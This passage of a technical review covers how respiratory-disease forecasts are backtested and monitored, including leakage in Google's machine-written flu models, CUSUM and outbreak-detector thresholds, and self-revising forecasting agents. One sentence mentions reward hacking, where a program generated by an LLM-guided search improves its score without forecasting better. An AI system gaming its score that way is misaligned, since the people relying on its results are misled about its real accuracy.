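| More than 25% | 18% | 0.69 |

The gain was 31% where the last count changed by more than a quarter, and there was none where it hardly changed. Sorting by the number of admissions added or removed showed a similar pattern, from 1.01 where the count changed by at most one admission to 0.81 where it changed by more than 25.

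A few forecasts account for much of the total. Bracher and Funk picked out the nine combinations of state and week with the largest revisions, out of 1,430. In those nine the ensemble's average WIS was 189 and Google's was 88. The difference of 101, multiplied by nine, is about 20% of the whole season's gain. The forecasts dated 28 December 2024 supplied another large share. Hospitals report erratically over the holidays, and Google's average WIS for that date was 49 against the ensemble's 73, which made up 28% of the total difference. (Some of the nine may fall on that date, so the two shares can overlap.)

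Bracher and Funk conclude that leakage explains virtually the whole gain. The evidence is strong, though it isn't a direct test. Large revisions cluster in holiday weeks, when admissions also change quickly, and a better model might gain most in those weeks even without revised data. The gain of 5% to 8% where revisions were small also fits their account a little awkwardly, although even a small revision helps, and they sorted only by the last data point when earlier ones may have changed too. Rerunning ERA's search on archived vintages would settle the question. Still, in the nine largest cases the ensemble's forecasts started from counts that turned out to be badly wrong, while Google's started from the corrected ones, and a gap of that size is hard to explain any other way.

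The program still matched the CDC ensemble where the data were stable, which Bracher and Funk call impressive, but it isn't clear that it would have done so in real time. For example, ERA replaced missing values with zeros. That may do little harm in settled data with few gaps, but a state that hadn't yet reported its latest week would appear to have had no patients that week.

Aygün and colleagues' other COVID-19 result needs similar caution. They report that 14 of the more than 30 strategies they tried beat the ensemble. The comparison covered three weekly forecast dates in April 2025 and again used revised data. With that many attempts and so short a test, some strategies would probably have beaten the ensemble by luck.

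Their paper also compares five language models on a flu forecasting task. Programs written by Gemini 2.5 Flash reached a WIS of 93.07 with ERA's search, and those by the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 72.70 (lower is better). Newer models write better code, but they may also have been trained on more text about past flu seasons, and the comparison can't separate these effects.

### The live season of 2025–26

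By the time Bracher and Funk's critique appeared, a revised version of the system had been used to forecast a live season. According to Google Research (2026), the team submitted weekly flu forecasts to FluSight from November 2025 and soon joined the hubs for COVID-19 and RSV. *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* (Martinson, Brenner and colleagues, 2026) reports that an ensemble of the machine-written models consistently matched or outperformed the CDC hub ensembles for all three diseases.

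A live test prevents all three leaks, because the outcome doesn't exist yet when the team submits. Bracher and Funk accept the result and see no conflict with their own. The new version combined many programs, whereas the old one selected a single program each time. A model's ranking can also change a lot between seasons. The live success is therefore good evidence for the new system but only weak evidence about the 2024–25 claim.

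The strength of the live evidence differs by disease. Nicholas Reich, a biostatistician at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, runs the public leaderboards for flu and COVID-19 and is a consultant to the project and one of Martinson's co-authors. His dual role matters little for flu, because CDC ranked Google's model first in its own evaluation. RSV had no public leaderboard in April 2026, and Google Research relied on internal analyses.

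The leaderboards also calculate WIS on a logarithmic scale, so forecasting 110 admissions in a state that has 100 gets the same penalty as forecasting 1,100 in a state that has 1,000. On the ordinary scale, the second error counts ten times as much. Martinson and colleagues also found that optimizing log-scale scores in ERA's search prevented reward hacking, in which a program improves its score without doing the task better.

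Live testing is slow, since a flu season comes once a year and a developer with 2,000 candidate programs can't wait a winter to judge each one. A single season also gives only a short record. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (Lessler, 2026) describes Influpaint, a flu model that was competitive with leading ensembles in retrospective tests. In live FluSight seasons from 2022 to 2025, its performance improved substantially from one season to the next, and in 2024–25 it was highly accurate but somewhat overconfident. Backtests are still the only practical way to develop a model, but a claim that it beats an existing forecast should rest on live submissions, as Bracher and Funk recommend.

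### New Zealand's winter of 2025

An agency can also measure how much revisions affect its own analyses. *Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand* (Plank, Young and colleagues, 2026) describes the country's first national programme of this kind, which produced 15 weekly reports from 6 June to 3 October 2025. The paper compares the trends the team reported during the season with estimates from the complete data.

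For COVID-19 cases, they also fitted the model to the final data cut off at the date of each weekly report, in addition to the weekly fits and the end-of-season fit. The cut-off fit and the weekly fit stop on the same day, so any difference between them comes from revisions. The cut-off fit differs from the end-of-season fit because the latter uses data from later weeks, which are not available in real time. A careless backtest that used the final data instead of the data available at the time would produce the cut-off fit.

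Live estimates of COVID-19 cases mostly agreed with the final ones. The largest gap came in late July, when the reports showed cases falling faster than they really were. Health officials revised the most recent counts upwards a week later, and the check confirmed that the low early counts had pulled the estimates down. The error came while the growth rate was briefly rising, when a health service would most want accurate estimates.

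Early counts of COVID-19 hospital admissions, by contrast, were too high, because the database that supplied quick figures included probable COVID-19 admissions, some of which officials removed after the final clinical coding. Officials often revised the count for a single day several times over the season, and the live estimates were too high in most weeks. Each day's flu and RSV counts changed at most once, and the live estimates for those diseases were closer to the final ones, except near the peaks.

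Plank and colleagues also evaluated forecasts for the next 28 days. The 95% intervals contained between 97.7% and 99.6% of later observations, depending on the series, so they were somewhat too wide. Reports before 1 August contained no forecasts, so some of the forecasts evaluated were not published at the time.

The team knew that revisions would be a problem but couldn't correct for them, because for earlier seasons they had only a single final dataset, with no record of how the counts had looked week by week. They now have 15 weekly files from 2025 to learn from, and they propose estimating the probability that a day's final count will be n, given that it stands at m after s days.

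### Archives of past vintages

An archive of vintages has to store two dates for every number. Database researchers call them valid time, when a fact holds, and transaction time, when someone recorded it. For a case count, these are the week people fell ill and the day the agency published the count.

*The Hidden Look-Ahead* shows that even with a complete archive, a backtest can use data that weren't yet available if the program selects the wrong version. Electricity forecasters keep every past run of a forecast, but each run is labelled with a time earlier than when anyone could download it. The same problem occurs with disease data. In the earlier example, the report on the week ending 14 November came out on 20 November. If a backtest of a forecast made on 18 November selects reports by the week they describe, it will use that report two days before it was published.

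Bracher and Funk point to existing systems that retrieve past snapshots, and to newer tools that build on them. One of the newer tools is EpiBenchmark, a framework by Lemaitre, Przykucki and Liu that fetches the reference data as of a stated date and freezes them for scoring. With a frozen copy, two teams that score identical forecasts in June and December get the same WIS, even if a state has corrected its winter counts in between. EpiBenchmark is at version 0.0.1, so it is too early to judge how widely forecasters will use it. EPI-Eval, a collection that republishes surveillance data in a common format, has a column for the vintage date, but the column is optional, so a developer can't assume that every dataset in such a collection supports a proper backtest.

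Along with the surveillance data, the model's other inputs need dates, including population figures, lists of search terms and any language model it uses. An agency can't recreate past versions of the data that it didn't save. Saving one file a week takes almost no effort, but an agency that starts this winter won't have a full season of revisions to learn from until next autumn.

### Scores by epidemic phase

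A backtest usually ends in one number for the season. An earlier example showed how average coverage can hide failures during growth, and average WIS can do the same, as in this invented season of 30 weeks:

| Phase | Weeks | Model's average WIS | Baseline's average WIS | Relative WIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 18 | 20 | 25 | 0.80 |
| Growth | 4 | 300 | 250 | 1.20 |
| Peak | 2 | 400 | 400 | 1.00 |
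| Decline | 6 | 150 | 250 | 0.60 |
| Whole season | 30 | 109 | 125 | 0.87 |

Over the season, the model beats a baseline that assumes next week will equal this week by 13%, mostly because it predicts the decline well. During the four weeks of growth, when a hospital has to decide whether to call in more staff, the model is 20% worse than the baseline. A hospital would do better to ignore the model in those weeks, but the season's score doesn't show this.

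Analysts need to define the phases before they look at the scores, or they can move the boundaries until the model looks good. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* used Rt to define them. Such labels are assigned in hindsight, so they are suitable for scoring, but a forecaster can't know at the time which phase the current week will turn out to belong to. CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026* (2026) handled this with a general warning that accuracy had again declined during rapid changes that season.

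It also helps to check coverage in each phase and the direction of the misses, since a model that always predicts too low during growth is more dangerous than one that misses in both directions. A table of results by date is useful too. Aygün and colleagues published a week-by-week leaderboard for ERA, and Bracher and Funk took the unusually large gain for 28 December 2024 as a hint of leakage.

Phase scores are based on little data. Fifty states in the same four weeks of growth provide fewer than 200 independent tests, because one national wave drives most of them. In Germany, Schienle found that most differences from the simple baseline were statistically significant only when the analysis took the separate age groups into account. Age groups add observations, but all from the same winter. Several seasons of growth weeks are better evidence than many places in one season, provided that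 reporting hasn't changed in between.

### Breaks that have not happened yet

Even a perfect backtest can include only changes that have already happened. For example, a test of Google Flu Trends on data from its first years could not include later changes to Google's search engine.

A few years without a serious break in reporting or behaviour are weak evidence that such breaks are rare. As a rough illustration, suppose a break has a one in ten chance of occurring in any year. A five-year archive will then contain no break 59% of the time (0.9 to the fifth power), and there is a 41% chance of at least one in the next five years. Five years without a break are also compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a yearly chance as high as 45%. Both calculations assume that years are independent.

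A new flu variant, subclade K of influenza A/H3N2, kept flu going in New Zealand into November and December 2025, unusually late for the southern hemisphere. Most of that activity came after the evaluation's weekly reports had ended, so the 99.6% coverage for flu doesn't show how the model would have handled it.

### Simulated breaks

A stress test is meant to fill this gap by inserting an artificial break into the data. The tester changes an archived season in a known way and reruns the rolling backtest. The change can be any of those described in earlier sections, such as a slow fall in ascertainment, a lengthening delay, a jump in reporting or a frozen feed. The tester then measures how large the errors become, how long they last, and whether the prediction intervals widen.

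Suppose hospitals report a steady 1,000 admissions a week until a new rule doubles the number they report. One model predicts that the last count will repeat, and another assumes that last week's growth will continue.

| Week | Reported admissions | Repeats the last count | Continues last week's growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
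| 4 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

Both models miss the jump, but the growth model then predicts a surge that doesn't come. It would do better in a real epidemic that doubled every week. Admissions would reach 4,000 in week 3, exactly as the growth model predicted, and the other model's forecast would be 2,000 too low. The counts up to week 2 are the same in both cases, so no model that receives only these counts can pass both tests. A stress test should therefore include a genuine surge of the same size. Otherwise it will favour models that respond little to sudden rises, and an agency may choose one that underpredicts a real outbreak.

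Testers can also replay a recorded break in the data. In the South Carolina measles outbreak, CDC's list included 76.5% of recent cases in late December, 25.7% on 6 January and 45.6% on 13 January. Suppose the list had covered the same shares of an imaginary outbreak with a constant 100 cases in every two-week period. A nowcast that assumed 76.5% throughout would estimate 34 cases on 6 January and 60 a week later, a false rise of 77%. In this test the recovery from the backlog is as misleading as the backlog, and an agency might not have thought to check the recovery.

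The great advantage of fully simulated data is that the true number of infections is known, so the model's estimate of infections can be scored directly. A backtest on real data can be scored only against reported numbers, so it can't reveal a fall in ascertainment. *The RAPIDD ebola forecasting challenge* (2018) reports an exercise in which modelling teams forecast synthetic Ebola outbreaks, which allowed a systematic comparison that is seldom possible in real outbreaks.

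The simulator's assumptions limit what such a test can prove. If infections in the simulator follow the renewal equation, a model built on the same equation has an unfair advantage. The problem is greater now that developers also train models on simulated epidemics. Influpaint, for example, did best when 70% of its training data were simulated. Testing it on outbreaks from the same simulator would be close to testing it on its training data.

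Some researchers test a model under a reporting system it wasn't trained on. Hu, Han and Liu (2026), in *Protocol-aware epidemic forecasting across heterogeneous public health surveillance systems*, built EpiMap-LLM, which gives a frozen language model a summary of recent case trends and learned information about how the data are reported, such as their frequency and pattern of revision. Removing the reporting information raised its mean absolute error by 9% on daily COVID-19 data and by 38% on weekly flu admissions, which are revised more heavily. The team also trained the model on each dataset and ran it on the other without further training, and it lost less accuracy than a simpler model did.

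This is at best a partial stress test. Moving from COVID-19 reports to flu admissions changes the disease, the signal and the frequency at once, while a real pipeline change usually alters one thing mid-season. The language models inside the system may also have been trained on text about the epidemics in the test data. An artificial break in a single series would be easier to interpret.

Stress tests are worth running because they take little effort and can expose a fragile model before an agency depends on it. They can't estimate how likely a break is, and they cover only the kinds and sizes of break that their designers included. Flu Trends had detectors meant to filter out short bursts of anxious searching, so it would probably have passed a stress test with such bursts and still failed in the long burst of 2012–13.

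## Watching a live model for drift

Once an agency deploys a model, it has to use live data to tell whether the model still works. The available checks differ mainly in how soon they give a result.

| Check | What staff look at | Earliest result |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Volume, missing values, number of reporters, delay profile | The day the data arrive |
| Outputs | Sudden jumps, disagreement between models | Before publication |
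| Independent signals | Wastewater, emergency visits, admissions | Days to about two weeks |
| Errors | Forecasts against reference data | The forecast horizon plus the reporting lag |

Early checks, such as looking for odd inputs, are quick but don't prove that a forecast is wrong. Forecast errors are direct evidence, but they can't be measured until the outcome is known.

### Checks on incoming data

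The Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, runs a model called Control Tower that predicts which inpatients need palliative care. According to *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice*, the model has 126 inputs and makes about 80,000 predictions a day. Four team members take turns checking a dashboard every Monday and Thursday, which takes five to ten minutes. The dashboard compares each input's values from the last two weeks with the training data, and tracks missing values and the number of predictions per day.

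The team noticed a gradual fall in one input, the troponin blood test for heart damage. The clinic had adopted a new laboratory code for the test that wasn't in the training data. The team found the fault without using patient outcomes, and linked the new code to the old input. A new diagnostic code for flu could cause the same problem in disease surveillance.

A dashboard with this many inputs also produces false flags. One of its screens turns an input red when a statistical test gives a p-value below 0.05, so about six of the 126 would turn red even if nothing had changed. The dashboard shows how much each input matters to the model, so staff can check the most important ones first.

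Alongside its flu admission forecasts, CDC publishes a check on how many hospitals reported. On 11 February 2026, it listed 26 states, the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico and the country as a whole as places where fewer than 80% of hospitals had sent complete data for the latest week. A warning that covers half the states gives readers little idea which forecasts to doubt. The change from the previous week would be more useful. A state that always has 78% of its hospitals reporting is on the list, but a state that drops from 97% to 81% isn't, although it has lost a sixth of its reporting hospitals.

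The delay profile is the mix of quick and slow reports in each update. In the earlier reporting triangle, 60 cases arrived a week late for every 100 that arrived on time. If the next update brings 90 late cases for every 100 on-time ones, reporting has probably slowed, and the nowcast needs attention. This check takes a week longer than the others because the late cases have to arrive first.

### Checks on the model's output

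During flu season, an agency can check a live model for drift by comparing its forecasts for the same week made at different times. Comparing this week's forecast with last week's is a poor test because the numbers should change during the season. If a model predicted 20,000 admissions for the week ending 12 December and now predicts 31,000 for the same week, seasonal growth can't explain the difference, because the first forecast already allowed for it. The latest data must have differed sharply from what the model had predicted. The agency can compare the size of this change with the changes in past seasons.

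Disagreement between models is another early sign of drift. CDC's *Forecasts of Flu Hospital Admissions* (2026) reports that in early December 43 groups contributed 53 forecasts to the ensemble. If the models that use only past admissions start to diverge from those that also use emergency visits, one of the two data sources may be faulty. Agreement is weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, since many of the models are trained on the same hospital counts and a fault in those counts would shift their forecasts together.

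### Checks against independent signals

Two signals make a good cross-check if they share few steps of the observation process. Admissions and emergency visits come from the same hospitals but reach CDC through different systems, so a fault in one system shouldn't affect the other. A cyberattack that shuts down a hospital would affect both, but wastewater data don't depend on hospitals.

The simplest cross-check is the ratio between two signals. If a state usually has 20 flu admissions for every 100 emergency visits for flu and that number falls to 12 over three weeks, either the disease or the data have changed. Most people visit an emergency department before they are admitted, so the signals need to be aligned in time first. Otherwise the ratio falls for a while at the start of every wave, even when nothing is wrong.

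### Errors, coverage and runs

Relative WIS is a better alarm for drift than raw WIS, because raw WIS rises as the epidemic grows. *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* (Frutos, Hines and colleagues, 2026) gives national scores for the FluSight ensemble and the baseline.

| Season | Ensemble WIS | Baseline WIS | Relative WIS | Coverage of 95% intervals |
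|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 2,590 | 3,716 | 0.70 | 80.8% |
| 2023–24 | 1,804 | 2,454 | 0.74 | 90.7% |
| 2024–25 | 2,828 | 5,025 | 0.56 | 91.7% |

The ensemble's error rose by 57% between the last two seasons, but the baseline's error doubled. An alarm on raw error would have gone off in the season when the ensemble had its largest lead over the baseline. Relative WIS, the ratio of the model's error to the baseline's, may hardly change when a reporting fault alters the counts, because both forecasts miss.

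An agency can track coverage over a moving window, such as the last ten weeks. If the 95% intervals are working properly and misses are independent, a given window will contain three or more misses only about 1% of the time, so three is a reasonable trigger. But ten weeks is a small sample, and if true coverage fell to 80%, a given window would contain three or more misses only about a third of the time.

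Coverage can also fall for reasons unrelated to drift. *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England* reports that 90% intervals for flu admissions usually contained more than 90% of outcomes, but that coverage dropped in mid-November because admissions rose earlier than expected.

Runs of errors in the same direction can reveal a bias that is too small to push outcomes outside the intervals. If errors are independent and equally likely to be too high or too low, the chance of eight overestimates in a row is 1 in 256. Google Flu Trends was too high in 100 of 108 weeks, so it must have had a run of at least 12 overestimates. Plank and colleagues found that live estimates of COVID-19 admissions in New Zealand were too high in most weeks, which would also have shown up as a run.

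The 1 in 256 chance of eight overestimates in a row applies to one particular set of eight weeks. The chance of such a run at some point in a 30-week season is about 5%, so two or three states out of 50 would have one by luck. The errors are also probably not independent. Two four-week-ahead forecasts made a week apart share three of those four weeks, so their errors tend to have the same sign. If each error has an 80% chance of repeating the sign of the last one, the chance of eight overestimates in a row is about 1 in 10.

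### The cumulative sum chart

A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, uses the size of the errors as well as their direction. It adds up small errors until the total is too large to ignore:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − k), with an alarm when S_t exceeds h

Here z_t is the standardised error in week t, which is the error divided by its standard deviation, and S starts at 0. Subtracting the allowance k each week keeps ordinary errors from accumulating. The maximum keeps S from falling so low during a good spell that it hides a later problem. This chart catches errors in only one direction, so an agency needs a second chart with the sign of z reversed.

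Suppose a model's usual error is 1,000 admissions, and it starts to predict 1,500 too few every week. If z is positive when the forecast is too low, then z is 1.5. With k = 0.5 and h = 4, the total rises by 1 each week:

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The alarm comes in week 5, because the week 4 total only equals the threshold of 4 and doesn't exceed it. If reference data arrive two weeks late, staff see the alarm in week 7. That is slow in a 30-week season, but a rule that flags only errors above two standard deviations would never have raised an alarm in this example. One bad week with z = 3 would raise the total to 2.5, and the total would then fall by 0.5 in each week without an error.

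A lower h gives earlier alarms but more false alarms. The next table shows the average time between false alarms for a model with no bias, assuming its errors are independent and normally distributed. The last column is for an agency that runs one chart for each of 50 states.

| h | Alarm in the example, with the two-week lag | False alarms, one chart | False alarms, 50 charts |
|---|---|---|---|
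| 4 | Week 7 | One in about 340 weeks | One in about 7 weeks |
| 3 | Week 6 | One in about 120 weeks | One in 2 to 3 weeks |
| 2 | Week 5 | One in about 39 weeks | About five in 4 weeks |

Lowering h from 4 to 2 shortens detection by two weeks but produces nearly nine times as many false alarms. Real forecast errors usually persist from week to week, which makes false alarms more common than the table shows.

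Using provisional counts shortens the lag but can cause false alarms. In the earlier backfill example, a perfect forecast was 25% higher than the first reported count. For a model whose usual error is 10%, that gives a z of 2.5 on the chart for overestimates, which would raise an alarm in week 3.

### How outbreak detectors set the expected range

Outbreak detection software also depends on an expected range for the case counts themselves, and two common methods set that range very differently.

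The Early Aberration Reporting System (EARS), which CDC adopted as its standard after 11 September 2001, needs very little history. *Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection* (Noufaily, Morbey and colleagues, 2019) describes its variants. C1 takes the mean and standard deviation of the previous seven counts and raises an alarm when the new count is more than three standard deviations above the mean. If the last seven days had 10, 12, 9, 11, 10, 12 and 13 cases, the mean is 11, the standard deviation is 1.4, and 16 cases would raise an alarm. C2 does the same but leaves out the two most recent days, so that the first cases of an outbreak don't raise the threshold. C3 combines the last three C2 values.

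The Farrington method, which the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) runs every week, uses about five years of history. It fits a regression with a long-term trend and a seasonal pattern, which gives an expected count μ for the current week and an upper threshold U. The observed count y then has an exceedance score:

X = (y − μ) / (U − μ)

An alarm goes off when the score X is 1 or more. With 20 expected cases and a threshold U of 32, a count of 35 scores (35 − 20)/(32 − 20) = 1.25. UKHSA sets U so that the count should exceed it by chance only once in 200 weeks.

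Bédubourg and Le Strat (2017), in *Evaluation and comparison of statistical methods for early temporal detection of outbreaks*, tested 21 methods on 231,000 simulated weekly series. About 6% of the tested weeks belonged to an outbreak. The table shows five of the methods.

| Method | Outbreak-free weeks with a false alarm | Outbreaks detected | Alarms that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farrington, improved | 1.0% | 43% | 58% |
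| Farrington, original | 2.3% | 57% | 45% |
| EARS C1 | 6.9% | 66% | 21% |
| EARS C2 | 8.5% | 68% | 25% |
| CUSUM | 44.0% | 81% | 10% |

No method did well on both counts, and Bédubourg and Le Strat concluded that none was reliable enough on its own for a large surveillance system. They used each method's default settings, so tuning might improve the results.

The CUSUM result is a reason for caution with the chart described earlier, because a CUSUM works only if the errors fed into it are centred on zero when nothing is wrong. With the study's settings (k = 1.04, h = 2.26), independent, normally distributed errors would trigger a false alarm only about once in ten years. But the simulated counts had trends, seasons and extra variation, and the software's expected values evidently did not remove them well enough.

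Noufaily and colleagues ran a similar test on daily data, in 16 scenarios modelled on English surveillance. The Farrington method raised a false alarm on 1.9% of days without an outbreak, and C1 on 7.8%. England's public health agency was analysing over 12,000 series a day, so those rates imply roughly 230 and 940 false alarms a day, far more than staff could investigate. RAMMIE, a method designed for daily data, typically detected outbreaks two to three days earlier than the Farrington method, but raised false alarms on 4.7% of days.

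### When history spoils the range

A past outbreak raises the expected range and can hide the next outbreak. If the last of the seven counts in the C1 example had been 27 instead of 13, the threshold would have doubled to about 32, and 30 cases the next day would have raised no alarm. The Farrington method reduces this problem by giving less weight to past weeks with unusually high counts. In Bédubourg and Le Strat's simulations, the largest past outbreaks reduced the chance of detecting a new one by only about 6%, but each series had just four of them.

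A pandemic is harder to handle because it distorts years of data, often in the opposite direction. *A “Pandemic-Proof” Methodology for Outbreak Detection Adapted From COVID-19’s Impact on Notifications* (van Deursen, Raven and colleagues, 2025) covers 25 notifiable diseases in the Netherlands from 2015 to 2023. Reports of ten fell significantly during the pandemic. Whooping cough reports fell to about 1% of their usual level in 2021 and were still at about a third of that level after restrictions had ended.

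The Dutch threshold uses the average and spread of the same time of year over the last five years. It replaces outbreak months with the average, but it leaves unusually low months alone. Take an invented disease that normally has about 500 cases in a given month:

| Cases in the last five years | Average | Alarm threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 450, 500, 550, 500, 500 | 500 | 576 |
| 450, 500, 550, 5, 5 | 302 | 889 |

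The two pandemic years lower the average but greatly increase the spread, which raises the threshold enough that an outbreak of 800 cases would go unnoticed. This effect probably explains why correcting for the pandemic lowered the whooping cough threshold by 200 cases at some points. For measles, mumps and hepatitis A, the corrected thresholds were generally higher, which suggests that the uncorrected ones would have raised false alarms.

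Van Deursen and colleagues tried three corrections: treating the pandemic months as missing, replacing them with the last value from before the pandemic, or replacing them with the earlier average. All three gave similar thresholds, and the number of alarms changed only for malaria and mumps. They did not test which correction detects real outbreaks best.

Another solution is to discard the old data. *Adapting the Flexible Farrington Algorithm for daily situational awareness and alert system* (Simms, Charlett and colleagues, 2025) describes how English health officials did this for COVID-19. They replaced the five-year baseline with 42 days of daily counts, ending 15 days before the current date. They then rated each of 316 local areas red, amber or green. Nobody knew when infections had truly risen in each area, so the team couldn't measure how many real increases the system caught.

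A model can't learn seasonal patterns from six weeks of data. *Comparing malaria early detection methods in a declining transmission setting* applied EARS and Farrington to 7.5 years of malaria data from the Amhara region of Ethiopia. EARS caught most outbreaks but also flagged ordinary seasonal increases as outbreaks, while the Farrington versions that accounted for seasons raised far fewer false alarms.

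### Outbreak or data fault

The main difficulty in monitoring is the one that the stress test ran into, where a real surge and a reporting change produced the same counts. Suppose a state's reported flu admissions double in a week, from 500 to 1,000. Here are four possible causes:

| | Real outbreak | More hospitals report | Backlog arrives | Hospitals test more patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported admissions | 500 → 1,000 | 500 → 1,000 | 500 → 1,000 | 500 → 1,000 |
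| Hospitals reporting | 100 → 100 | 50 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| Admissions that happened this week | 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Emergency visits for flu | 2,500 → 5,000 | 2,500 → 2,500 | 2,500 → 2,500 | 2,500 → 2,500 |

The agency can identify the second cause from the reporter count and the third from the admission dates. To tell wider testing from a real outbreak, it needs a second signal. If emergency departments are also testing more people, visits diagnosed as flu will rise too, so the agency needs a signal that doesn't depend on testing, such as wastewater or visits for fever and cough.

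This approach worked in autumn 2024, after the federal reporting requirement had lapsed. *flu october 2024* (2024), a web page of flu estimates, reports that the share of hospitals sending data fell from nearly 100% to well below 50%. Its author divided reported admissions by the share of hospitals reporting, so 300 admissions from 40% of hospitals became 750. That correction is wrong if the hospitals still reporting differ from the rest, but emergency department data supported the result.

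Sometimes a correction for changes in testing causes false alarms. The English system originally adjusted for the number of COVID-19 tests in each area. In March 2021, secondary schools began testing pupils regularly with rapid tests, which sharply increased the number of tests. In a simplified example, an area has 50 cases a day from 1,000 tests, or 5%. With school testing, it has 60 cases from 5,000 tests, or 1.2%. When testing falls back to 1,000 a day, a model fitted to the 1.2% rate predicts 12 cases, so the usual 50 look like a large outbreak.

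Simms and colleagues report that more areas turned red about a week after the surge, as testing volumes fell. The team then removed the number of tests from the model, and their example area went from red to green. Dropping the test numbers stopped the false alarms, but the system no longer adjusted for testing, so a lasting increase in testing could now look like a rise in infections.

A false red rating could do harm. In late summer 2020, red areas had priority for extra testing and contact tracing, which could find more cases and make a wrong rating look correct, as in the earlier example of restaurant inspections.

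### Automatic corrections

Some systems correct themselves when errors appear, which saves time and staff. But they treat the reported numbers as true, so they also adapt to data faults. For example, if a fault removed 20% of admissions from the data for six weeks, such a system would adapt to the low counts, which would stay in the record if someone later repaired the feed but not the past counts.

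| Automatic response | What it changes | What remains after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Recalibration | A factor that multiplies the forecast | Forecasts about 20% too low |
| Reweighting an ensemble | Each model's share of the ensemble | Too much weight on models that predict low |
| Adaptive intervals | The width of the intervals | Intervals that are too wide |
| Retraining | The model's parameters | A false dip in the training data |
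| Self-revising agent | Stored notes and rules | False lessons, possibly used for other places too |

Recalibration is the simplest case. If true admissions are 1,000 but the data contain only 800, the system learns to multiply its forecasts by 0.8. After the feed recovers, it keeps predicting 800 until enough new errors accumulate to undo the factor. The same adjustment would have been right if admissions had really fallen and stayed lower.

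Frutos and colleagues tested reweighting on three flu seasons. They scored each model over the last two, four or six weeks and gave it a weight proportional to exp(−θ × its relative WIS), where θ controls how strongly the ensemble favours models that scored well recently. With θ = 2, a model with a relative WIS of 0.8 gets 2.2 times the weight of one with 1.2. They capped each model's weight at 30%. The table shows national scores for two of the six versions relative to the unweighted ensemble, so numbers below 1 are improvements.

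| Season | Weighted median, six weeks | Weighted mean, two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 0.97 | 2.32 |
| 2023–24 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 2024–25 | 1.08 | 0.80 |

At least one weighted version beat the unweighted ensemble each season, but nobody could have known in advance which one. The weighted version that did best in 2024–25 had more than twice the unweighted ensemble's error two years earlier. Frutos and colleagues therefore suggest that the unweighted median may still be the better choice. The weights also depended on data available at the time, so incomplete reports could have shifted them. *Adaptive COVID-19 Trajectory Forecasting Using MAB-Inspired Ensemble Weighting* (2026) tests another weighting scheme, but only on finalised counts, so its results don't show how the scheme would handle incomplete reports.

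Adaptive intervals widen after a miss and narrow after a hit. *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series* (2026) gives the basic rule:

q_{t+1} = q_t + ηR_t(err_t − α)

In the simplest case, q is the distance from the forecast to either end of the interval. err_t is 1 after a miss and 0 after a hit, α is the intended share of misses, and ηR_t scales each change in q. For an 80% interval α is 0.2, so if ηR_t is 100 admissions, a miss adds 80 to q and a hit subtracts 20. These changes cancel out when one week in five is a miss, the intended rate.

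*Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction* (2023) applied a fuller version to the national hub's four-week-ahead ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in California. The method corrected the ensemble's repeated underprediction in the winter wave of 2020–21. It also used past forecasts, cases and deaths from all 50 states. Most states had that wave at about the same time, so errors in one state helped predict errors in others.

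Under the basic rule, a data fault that caused six misses in a row would add 480 to the margin, and removing that increase would take 24 weeks without a miss. Adaptive intervals can also hide drift from the coverage check. If the forecasts get steadily worse, the intervals widen and coverage stays near 80%, so staff also need to watch the interval width.

### Agents that learn from their own errors

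In *EpiEvolve*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built an agent around a language model that predicts the trend in COVID-19 hospitalisations in each American state as one of five categories, from "substantial decreasing" to "substantial increasing". They trained the model on data up to 31 May 2021 and then left it unchanged. When each week's outcomes arrive, the agent writes a one-sentence note about each forecast. Every four weeks it turns recurring errors into rules. For each new forecast, it looks up eight similar past cases and any rules that apply.

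Under one rule, the forecast should be a moderate increase if a variant is "emerging", at least two of the last five weeks were stable and vaccination is below 75%. In June 2022 the rule helped the agent correctly predict a rise in Florida, where the unaided model predicted no change. The rule's confidence score then rose from 0.71 to 0.73.

The test covered 4,050 forecasts over 81 weeks and five successive variant periods. Recovery time is the number of weeks a method took after a new variant to reach its later average accuracy for that variant.

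| Method | Accuracy | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged language model | 56.1% | 5 weeks |
| Same model, retrained during the test | 56.6% | 5 weeks |
| Stored cases without notes or rules | 59.1% | 4 weeks |
| EpiEvolve | 62.9% | 2 weeks |

Retraining barely helped, which is some evidence that an agent's notes can adapt faster than a model's parameters. The COVID-19 hub's ensemble scored only 32.5%, but this comparison is weak because the hub's teams predicted numbers of admissions, which Lu and colleagues converted into the five categories. The language model was released in 2025, so it may also have learned about these waves in training. All four methods in the table would share that advantage, so it matters less when comparing them with one another.

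EpiEvolve declares a shift when its average error rises more than two standard deviations above normal, or when a new variant becomes dominant. Four of its seven declared shifts followed a new variant and three followed errors alone. A reporting fault would also raise the error. If hospitals in one state reported late over Christmas, the data could appear to show a sharp fall. EpiEvolve would then record that its forecast of a rise was wrong and might write a rule to predict falls in similar conditions. Because it shares its notes and rules across states, the mistake could affect forecasts in places where reporting was normal. Lu and colleagues did not test EpiEvolve with faulty data.

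One advantage of the notes over retrained parameters is that staff can read them and delete a bad rule. To find that rule, someone still has to know that the data were wrong that week.

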